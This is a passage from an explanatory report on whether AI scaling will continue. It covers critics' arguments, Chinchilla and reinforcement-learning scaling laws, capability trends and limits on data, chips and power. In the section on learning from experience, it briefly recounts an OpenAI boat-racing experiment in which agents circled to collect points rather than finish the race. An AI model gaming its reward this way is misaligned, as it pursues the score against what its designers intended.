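Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction and $\gamma$ sets how much weight later rewards get. Suppose a taxi driver expects to earn $200 in a shift. She earns $20 in the first hour, sees the streets emptying and now expects only $100 more. With $\gamma = 1$, the term in brackets is 20 + 100 − 200, or −80. With $\alpha = 0.1$, her estimate for such shifts falls to $192 before this one is over. Transformer notes that the brain's dopamine system appears to use the same algorithm.

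Sutton's point about goals applies well to pure text prediction and less well to current training. A model trained to make programs pass their tests has a goal, takes actions and learns from the results, though Transformer points out that most of what models know still comes from human text. Sutton's other complaint, that a model stops learning when the company releases it, still applies. The taxi driver, by contrast, keeps correcting her estimates for as long as she works.

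### Weak generalisation and no lasting memory

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, did as much as anyone to establish scaling. In another interview with Patel, in November 2025, he said that models generalise much worse than people do. He compared them to a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming by practising for 10,000 hours. In his comparison, a second student who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career, because whatever made her learn quickly will help her elsewhere.

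Sutskever used this to explain why models with excellent test scores can fail at ordinary work. A model may fix one bug but introduce another, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He suggested that this happens partly because companies choose training tasks with the tests in mind. Transformer quotes his conclusion that the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He clarified soon afterwards that scaling would keep producing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing.

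The weak point in Sutskever's argument is the inference that because models generalise worse than people, they lack something scale can't supply. If models generalise better with each generation, further scaling may eventually close the gap. He offered examples and an intuition that many researchers share, but no measurement showing that the gap stays the same size as models grow.

Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founders, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Among other gaps, he said, models lack continual learning, so you can't tell one something and expect it to remember. He also criticised reinforcement learning. After a long attempt at a problem, a model may receive only one mark, right or wrong. If an attempt of 10,000 tokens ends in the right answer, simple versions of the method make all 10,000 tokens more likely, including those where the model was going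 the wrong way. A person would look back and work out which steps had helped.

Continual learning is hard partly because new training tends to overwrite old knowledge. A developer would also have to ensure that one customer's secrets didn't reach another, and that a model that had passed its safety tests stayed safe as it kept learning. Models rely for now on written notes, which work well for facts, such as which supplier sends invoices late, but less well for judgement that an employee develops over a year and couldn't write down.

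In October 2025, Karpathy found coding agents of little help on one of his projects. By January 2026, he reported that agents wrote most of his code. This is a large change in his view of what agents can do, but it doesn't settle his point about memory, since an agent can write good code in every session without learning from earlier ones.

### Rules and symbols

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are unreliable outside the range of their training examples. In an early experiment, he trained a simple network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even numbers, which always end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it got the last digit wrong. A person would have noticed that the rule was to copy, but the network had learned that the last digit is always 0. Marcus concluded that AI needs symbols, meaning variables that can hold any value and rules that apply whatever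 the value is. Jacob Browning and LeCun replied that such symbols can emerge inside a neural network through learning, without being built in.

A current system can avoid the copying problem by writing and running a one-line program. Marcus sees this as a hybrid of network and symbols that confirms his diagnosis, while a supporter of scaling sees a language model using a tool. Either way, the copying failure no longer limits what the whole system can do. The objection still applies to the network's choice of which program to write, because it may choose badly in an unfamiliar situation.

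Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, offer a newer version of the argument. They think language models reason deeply only in mathematics and coding, because those fields already have rigorous concepts to build on. For other fields, they propose making the concepts explicit, for example in knowledge graphs (networks of facts linked by named relations), and generating training exercises from them. Small specialist models would learn from the exercises, and another small model would divide each question among them. To evaluate a new drug, for instance, that model might consult a legal specialist and a biochemical one.

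Checkable answers could equally explain why models do well in mathematics and coding. A field with an automatic score but no formal concepts, such as a new video game, could help separate the two explanations. Writing down a field's concepts is also difficult. Transformer recounts how AI researchers in the 1970s coded doctors' rules for diagnosing bacterial infections and lost whatever the doctors couldn't put into words.

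Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, doubts that language models can produce truly new ideas. He compares a model to a net that has small holes no matter how densely you weave it. His company, Unreasonable Labs, reports that its system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet with a structure like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor gave the same problem to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and it produced a similar design that looked passable to them. Scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades, so the example is weak evidence that Cao's system can do something language models can't.

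### Claims that AGI is impossible

A few researchers go much further than these critics and claim to have shown that nobody can build AGI, or at least not by machine learning. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), the most prominent example, claims to prove formally that creating human-level cognition by learning from data is intractable. Intractable means that the resources required grow so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount would be enough.

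They imagine an engineer with a supply of examples, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it. The engineer must find a program $A$, no longer than a set limit, that chooses a suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance:

$$\Pr\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \ \ge\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon$$

$B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, $B_s$ contains those that suit situation $s$, and $\epsilon$ is a small margin. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are suitable, the program has to do only a little better than 1%.

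The proof connects this task to a problem that computer scientists already regard as intractable. You are given examples of inputs with yes-or-no labels. You are told that either a short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does meaningfully better than guessing, and you must decide which is true. An efficient learning method that succeeded on every possible source of examples would solve this problem, because you could run it and see whether it beat chance. So if the problem is intractable, no such method exists.

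Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts the long-known result that no method can learn from every possible source of examples. But he argues that an engineer building AGI needs a method that works on only one source, human behaviour, which is highly structured (human chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess). The proof that learning human cognition is intractable uses no facts about human behaviour. You could therefore replace "human cognition" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a standard set of photographs, and prove that task intractable too, even though neural networks learned to do it in 2012.

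To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it is among the hard cases. They could argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose output is practically impossible to learn from examples, such as the scrambling functions used in cryptography. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people have limited working memory and would need pen and paper. If the examples include the written steps, the learning problem may become much easier. The proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a particular design to find some patterns more easily than others. Guerzhoy adds that his rebuttal does not show that AGI is achievable.

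Language models already predict what people write far better than chance, so it is hard to read the theorem as a fact about human behaviour. A defender could reply that the theorem concerns how the resources needed grow as situations become more complex, and that the models have handled only the easier cases.

The existence of brains doesn't by itself refute the proof, because van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thought may be computation and deny only that engineers could feasibly recreate it through machine learning. They could add that evolution never had to reproduce a target chosen in advance. Children are a harder case for them, since every child learns the language and customs of a particular community from a limited number of examples. If children succeed because evolution gave them helpful biases, the right biases make at least this part of the problem tractable. The proof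 doesn't rule out engineers finding biases that work as well.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues instead that AGI is impossible because mathematics can't adequately model the kind of system AGI would have to reproduce. The essay rejects the standard objection that brains are physical systems and computers can simulate physical systems. A simpler objection is that engineers may not need a model of the brain, since language models learned to write English before anyone had written down a complete theory of it.

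*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every system, whether it is a general intelligence, and that an AI therefore can't certify itself as one. The same kind of theorem shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it sorts lists correctly, but programmers still write sorting programs and can prove that particular ones work.

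### What the critics would build, and who is paying

Investors have put substantial sums into several of the alternatives. The amounts below are from Transformer, except for Safe Superintelligence's total, which is from late 2025.

| Company | Approach | Money raised |
|---|---|---:|
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | World models that predict abstract representations | Over $1 billion |
| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | World models that generate interactive scenes | $1 billion |
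| Odyssey | General-purpose world models | $310 million |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | Reinforcement learning without human data | Over $1 billion |
| Unreasonable Labs (Cao) | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million |
| Safe Superintelligence (Sutskever) | Undisclosed | About $3 billion |

The total is a little over $6 billion, or about 2% of what Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend in 2025. Chollet has co-founded a smaller company, Ndea, which uses neural networks to guide a search for short programs that solve a problem. Fixing the memory problem Karpathy complains about would mean adding to language models more than replacing them.

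Silver led DeepMind's reinforcement-learning research and studied under Sutton. He wants AI to learn entirely from experience and play, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess well enough to beat Stockfish, a leading chess program. Outside games, someone has to supply the reward, and a badly chosen one can be dangerous. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that a system trained on human writing at least starts from something close to ordinary human values, which a system that learns only from its own experience would lack.

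World models will also need scale. Oliver Cameron, Odyssey's chief executive, calls today's models "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". Improving them will take far more data, ideally video of everyday tasks filmed from a person's own viewpoint. Such video is much scarcer than text, and some start-ups pay people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, predicted in March 2026 that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money.

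The leading AI companies are also exploring alternatives. Google DeepMind builds world models, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new architectures. If one of the critics' ideas works, these companies already have the chips and staff to adopt it on a large scale.

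## Whether more computing still buys more capability

Researchers can predict fairly well how a language model's errors shrink as its developer uses more compute for training. They have a much harder time predicting what the model will be able to do. Developers have also changed how they use compute since 2024, so evidence about one kind of scaling doesn't necessarily apply to another.

### The Chinchilla law

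The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The loss $L$ measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens.

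$E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain which word follows "She ordered the". $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra error from the model's limited size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra error from training on a limited amount of text. The exponents set how quickly these two errors shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. Their sum is the reducible error, the only part of the loss that more compute can remove.

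The published constants were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. They give the following errors for two real models and two hypothetical ones. The terms may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Reducible error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 0.303 |
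| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 |
| Chinchilla with 10 times the compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.175 |
| Chinchilla with 100 times the compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.124 |

Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with roughly the same compute, but Gopher was four times as large and was trained on far less text. An earlier scaling law had encouraged this imbalance by implying that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate, and built Chinchilla to test the idea. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

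If the developer keeps that balance, ten times the compute multiplies both model size and data by about 3.2 and cuts the reducible error from 0.247 to 0.175, or by 29%. Each further tenfold increase cuts the remaining reducible error by another 29%, but the absolute reductions shrink, from 0.072 in the first step to 0.051 in the second and 0.036 in the third. Halving the reducible error takes about 100 times the compute.

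The original constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original team's fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data term by about 13%. The reported margin of error was so narrow that justifying it would have taken some 600,000 training runs. In the corrected fit, $E$ is 1.82, and ten times the compute cuts Chinchilla's reducible error from 0.157 to 0.104. This leaves less error to remove than the original constants implied, but each tenfold increase in compute still removes about a third of what remains.

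The advice to scale model size and training data together still holds after the correction. The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, whereas the published ones implied about 70. A separate check in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) also supports equal scaling and puts the true margin of error at more than forty times the reported one.

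The formula is less reliable as a forecast. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla method, when fitted to small training runs, predicts the loss of larger runs poorly and gets worse as the gap in compute widens. It is therefore unsuitable for estimating the loss of a model a thousand times larger than those in the fit. Companies also depart from the 20-to-1 ratio on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained on far more text is cheaper to run, which matters more to a company with millions of users.

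### From error to ability

In the worked example, ten times the compute lowers the total loss from 1.94 to 1.87, less than 4%. The probability that the model typically assigns to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%, and even a perfect predictor would reach only 18.5%. These small gains multiply over a passage, so the larger model assigns a 1,000-token passage a probability about 10³¹ times higher than the smaller one does.

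Neither number shows whether the larger model can now find a bug in a program. The loss is an average over every token, and many tokens have little to do with ability. Predicting whether a writer chose "big" or "large" affects the loss but doesn't measure reasoning. A minus sign in an equation is also one token, but getting it wrong can make the whole answer wrong. A small fall in the average could come from slightly better guesses about style or from a large improvement on the few tokens that depend on ability.

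For the same reason, $E$ does not limit how intelligent a model can become. A model would have to be very good at mathematics to predict a mathematician's next line as well as possible. A model could also get close to $E$ and still do badly on the small part of the text that is hardest to predict. The scaling law is therefore good evidence that prediction will keep improving, but weak evidence about which abilities will come with it.

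Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, tries to estimate ability from loss by converting the scaling law into scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. He treats a score of 90% as a stand-in for AGI. On his curve, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points at 10²⁵ FLOP but less than one point beyond 10²⁷. He takes this as a sign that scale alone will not lead to AGI. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so the curve had to flatten however capable the models were, and the flattening does not show whether more compute would improve their performance on harder tasks.

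### From larger pretraining to reinforcement learning

Until GPT-4, OpenAI improved its models mainly by scaling up pretraining. Each generation used about 100 times as much compute as the last, which is enough, based on the published constants, to halve the reducible error. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern.

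Many people were disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow compared it with a trend extrapolated from Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta had released eight of these, of very different sizes, within eight months, so differences between them mostly reflect scale rather than better methods. GPT-4.5 did about as well as the trend predicted for its compute, or better. A trend from one company's models is only a rough guide to another's, but the result suggests that pretraining kept working and that something else had become a better use of resources. Josh You of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

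Additional compute improved models more when developers used it for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 was probably the first numbered GPT model to take less training compute than its predecessor. Most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. The methods behind reasoning models then let them match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get the same result by cutting pretraining to $20 million and keeping later training at $2 million.

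This estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The company was spending more on experiments, and it had limited time and data for applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. GPT-5 is therefore poor evidence that compute had stopped mattering. Epoch AI expected training runs to start growing again, because compute for reinforcement learning was rising about tenfold every four months and would soon make up a large part of the total.

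### How reinforcement learning scales

Reinforcement learning has scaling laws too, but they have a different shape. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on training runs in which models solved mathematics problems with checkable answers. They found that the success rate $R_C$ after compute $C$ follows an S-shaped curve:

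$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the success rate at the start and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. ($A$ and $B$ are unrelated to those in the Chinchilla law.) A model that starts at 25% with a ceiling of 61% and $B = 1$ reaches 43% at $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 58% with ten times as much compute. Another tenfold increase adds about three percentage points, bringing it to just under 61%.

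Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run and extrapolated to 100,000, and the model's actual results followed the prediction closely. However, this tested the curve over only a doubling of computing. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that such predictions were more reliable for some subjects and mixtures of training problems than for others.

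A ceiling on this curve applies only to one model, one set of problems and one training method. In one experiment, Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% by doing the calculations in the network's last layer at higher numerical precision, so the lower ceiling reflected rounding errors, not a limit of reinforcement learning. Larger models also had higher ceilings.

Pretraining affects how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on records of human chess games and then rewarded them for solving chess puzzles. A model's loss after pretraining predicted how well it would play after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more games improved faster. As the total computing budget grew, the best share to use for reinforcement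 learning rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. A language model with a billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, also gained more from reinforcement learning after longer pretraining. These models are tiny compared with commercial ones, but if the pattern holds for large models, companies will need to keep scaling both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it more likely to use methods it already had. In the second case, the benefits would run out once the model used its best methods every time. One way to check is to give a model many attempts at each problem and count how many problems it solves at least once. After training on mathematics, Cheng and colleagues' models usually solved more problems on the first attempt than before, but often fewer within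 1,024 attempts. On a planning task that the original model almost never solved, one of the trained models improved its first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

Cheng and colleagues also found that the trained model used fewer distinct strategies per question, but about 13% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts. The original model may still use some of those strategies, but too rarely for them to show up in 16 attempts. Shen and colleagues found something similar in chess. On hard puzzles, training brought out correct moves that had been almost absent before, but it also reinforced some wrong ones. So reinforcement learning can extend what a model does in practice, at least where it starts out weak, though it isn't clear how far beyond the original model's abilities this can go.

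### Ord's argument about cost

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Oxford researcher Toby Ord argues that the gains from reasoning models took little compute at first but will soon take a great deal. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing its scores on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Letting the model use 100 times more compute while answering raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Increasing the compute for reinforcement learning by 100 times raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, getting from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o1 and its successor o3 fits this estimate, since the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

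Ord then compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. Earlier research suggests that 100 times more pretraining compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, it would need six instead of three, or a million times more compute, to match one GPT generation.

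Companies could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost by less than 10%. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord thought xAI's Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025 and that other companies were close. In November 2025 he expected perhaps another jump or two from increases of 10 or 100 times, after which cheap gains would end.

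That would leave inference scaling. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for long reasoning every time somebody asks a question. In the comparison Ord uses, most of the reasoning model's improvement over an ordinary model came from letting the reasoning model write about 30 times as many tokens. He regards this as giving the model more time rather than more intelligence.

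Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any fixed level of performance falls quickly, very roughly by a factor of five to ten each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to answer about 27% of the questions in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell by less, a factor of about three in eight months. If costs fall tenfold each year, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it will cost $500 two years later.

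Epoch AI also considers the 10,000-fold figure shaky. It depends on slopes read from a few points on charts with no numbers on their axes, and the charts show early models that OpenAI had little reason to train efficiently. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best method had more than twice the slope of a common alternative. But Epoch AI accepts much of Ord's case, including that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by enabling models to use longer outputs, and that those outputs cost money.

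On the reply's figures, new abilities are expensive to run at first and cheap later, so inference costs would delay their spread more than they would limit what AI can do. But costs at the frontier can still rise. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required costlier models. If each new level of ability cost 20 times more to run than the last and prices fell fivefold a year, the best AI would still get more expensive in any year that brought a new level.

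Higher spending per task doesn't necessarily mean that each dollar buys less work. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, points out that models use more compute partly because they do larger tasks. An agent that works through a five-hour programming task will write more than one that answers a single question. Ord's worry applies when a model needs far more compute for a task of the same size. Redwood Research thinks most recent progress probably did not come from such unsustainable increases.

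### Progress on the broadest measures

The broadest measures track capability over time rather than per unit of compute, but compute has grown fairly steadily. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year, by multiplying three growth rates. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on compute, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third.

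The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its basic assumption is that a model's chance of success depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. If models A and B took an easy test and models B and C took a hard one, B's results make it possible to compare A with C. The index can therefore keep rising after models have mastered the older tests.

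GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI put growth at about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. The best score rose 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, so it was still growing at that pace in autumn 2026. Genewein and colleagues estimate that this growth amounts to about 15 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute.

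Equal gains on the index need not have equal practical value. A rise from 150 to 165 could matter much more to an employer than a rise from 135 to 150, or much less. The index also covers only abilities that benchmarks measure, and it can track further progress only while there are tests that the best models still fail.

METR's 50% time horizons have a more natural unit, hours of skilled human work.

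| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

Estimates of how fast the horizon is growing depend on the starting year. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR found a doubling time of about 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Five months earlier, using METR's previous set of tasks, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated a doubling time of 210 days for the whole record and 135 days for 2025 alone. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he warned that a single jump with the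 release of o3 could explain the apparent acceleration.

The forecast depends heavily on which rate is used. Starting from 16 hours, a model needs about 3.4 more doublings to manage a month of full-time work. That takes ten months at the fast rate and nearly two years at the slow one.

In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 in the table predate the correction. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, a 20% cut equals about a month of progress, so the correction matters little for the overall trend. The task set is a bigger limitation. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, evaluators need plenty of tasks that it fails, and they have few that are long enough. As a result, the series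 has been unable since spring 2026 to show whether progress in the best models is speeding up or slowing down.

The index has risen roughly linearly since 2024, while time horizons have grown exponentially, even though both measure many of the same models. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether exponential growth in effective compute will produce linear or exponential growth in capability. The answer depends partly on which measure you think is closer to what matters.

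### How a plateau would first show

Nobody can tell from these trends alone when they will end. Processor clock speeds rose for decades, then levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot, and nobody could have predicted the timing from the earlier speeds alone. Genewein and colleagues think progress could continue for the rest of the decade without a major obstacle, but also that the present approach could reach its natural limits by then.

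If the time horizon follows an S-shaped curve, a slowdown would be hard to detect until late. For example, if the horizon initially doubled every 89 days and was heading for a ceiling of 100 hours, its doubling time at 10 hours would still be only 99 days, a difference that nobody could detect in METR's data. About nine months later, the horizon would reach 50 hours and the doubling time would be 178 days. The slowdown would then be easy to see, but only one doubling would be left. Shen and colleagues had the same problem in their chess experiments, where they couldn't estimate the ceiling on reinforcement learning because most of their runs were too short to reach it.

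Developers would probably be the first to notice if more computing stopped producing more capable models. They use small training runs to predict the results of large ones, so it would be a warning sign if a large run's loss came out well above the forecast, or if its gains from reinforcement learning stopped early. They might not publish such a result, and a single disappointment would prove little. Many people saw GPT-4.5 as the start of a plateau in early 2025, but within six months OpenAI released a better model that probably took less compute to train.

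Outsiders could see an early sign in prices if progress came to depend on Ord's kind of inference scaling. The best models would need more and more compute for tasks of the same length, and cheaper models would stop catching up with them. At present cheaper models catch up quickly.

The clearest public evidence of a stall would be a year in which every leading developer's score on the Epoch index rose by only a few points, while compute kept growing and the index still included tests that models failed. A few slow months would not be enough. Many people thought AI had stalled in 2024, but Epoch AI later dated the start of faster growth in capability to April of that year.

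## Whether data, chips, power or money will run short

Progress could slow even if extra compute keeps improving the models, because developers may be unable to keep adding it. Larger training runs need more data, chips, electricity and money, and a shortage of any one of these could delay the runs.

The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), which estimated how much of each physical input one developer could obtain by 2030 and how large a training run that would allow. Epoch AI counted chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak computing power. Latency is the time taken by steps that must happen one after another, which extra chips can't shorten.

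| Limit | Supply for one developer in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

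Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to run short first, then chips.

Suppose a company finishes a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026. To reach 2 × 10²⁹, it must multiply its compute by 400. If compute grows fivefold a year, this takes $\ln 400 / \ln 5$, or about 3.7 years, so the company gets there in autumn 2030. At fourfold growth it gets there in spring 2031, and at 2.5-fold growth in mid-2033.

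### Data

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared the projected growth of training sets with the estimated total stock of public text written by people. If the trends they observed continue, training sets will be as large as that stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if companies train small models on extra text.

At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 40 trillion tokens, and one of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 800 trillion. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words, many of which are probably too low-quality to be worth training on.

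The Chinchilla law gives a rough estimate of the effect of running out of text. With the published constants, 400 times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 59% if model size and data grow together, but by only about 26% if data stays at 40 trillion tokens and all the extra compute goes into a larger model. The law is unreliable so far beyond the models used to fit it, but it suggests that a shortage of text would waste much of the extra compute in pretraining.

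Developers have several ways to cope with a shortage of human-written text. Epoch AI thought images, audio and video could roughly triple the available data, and developers can also train on the same text more than once. Villalobos and colleagues suggested using synthetic data, which models generate and leading companies already use, and methods that learn more from each example. Reinforcement learning needs even less human text, but it needs varied tasks that can be scored reliably. A shortage of text would therefore probably hold back skills that are hard to score, such as negotiating a merger, much more than programming.

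### Chips and memory

Epoch AI uses chip sales to track how much AI computing capacity the world adds each quarter. Since 2024 these additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, down from roughly six in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the change isn't statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Supply can still jump quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the Google chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had twice the total computing power of those it shipped in the second.

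The leading developers' computing power has been growing faster than the industry's because they have been taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates, mainly from the power capacity of OpenAI's data centers, that the company's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total tripled each year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the total at the end of 2025. If two companies start with 20% and grow fourfold a year while the total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that they can't grow faster than the world's supply, and continuing to grow fourfold would require the industry to more than double its spending every year.

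Memory is a growing part of the problem. A model's parameters sit in memory next to the chip, which has to read the ones it needs each time it produces a token. A model with a trillion parameters stored at half a byte each needs 500 gigabytes of very fast memory. By May 2026 memory accounted for nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) reports that Meta blamed higher component prices when it raised its spending forecast. Some of the growth in AI spending is therefore going to higher prices rather than more hardware. If a company spends 77% more and prices rise by 20%, it gets about 48% more hardware.

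In January 2026 TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, said it would spend up to $56 billion on expanding capacity that year. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that customers were still asking for more.

Training also competes with serving customers for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run models is growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand for tokens about tenfold, though the demand estimate relies on rough proxies. Companies can respond by raising prices, moving ordinary users to smaller models or serving models more efficiently. They can also train less, which would slow progress at the frontier even if the total supply of chips kept growing quickly.

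### Power

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training cluster needed 27 megawatts. The larger run would take 5,000 times as much compute. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of four, lower-precision arithmetic by a factor of two and a longer run by a factor of three. That leaves about 200 times as much power, or roughly six gigawatts. An aluminum smelter, one of the most power-intensive kinds of factory, uses about one gigawatt.

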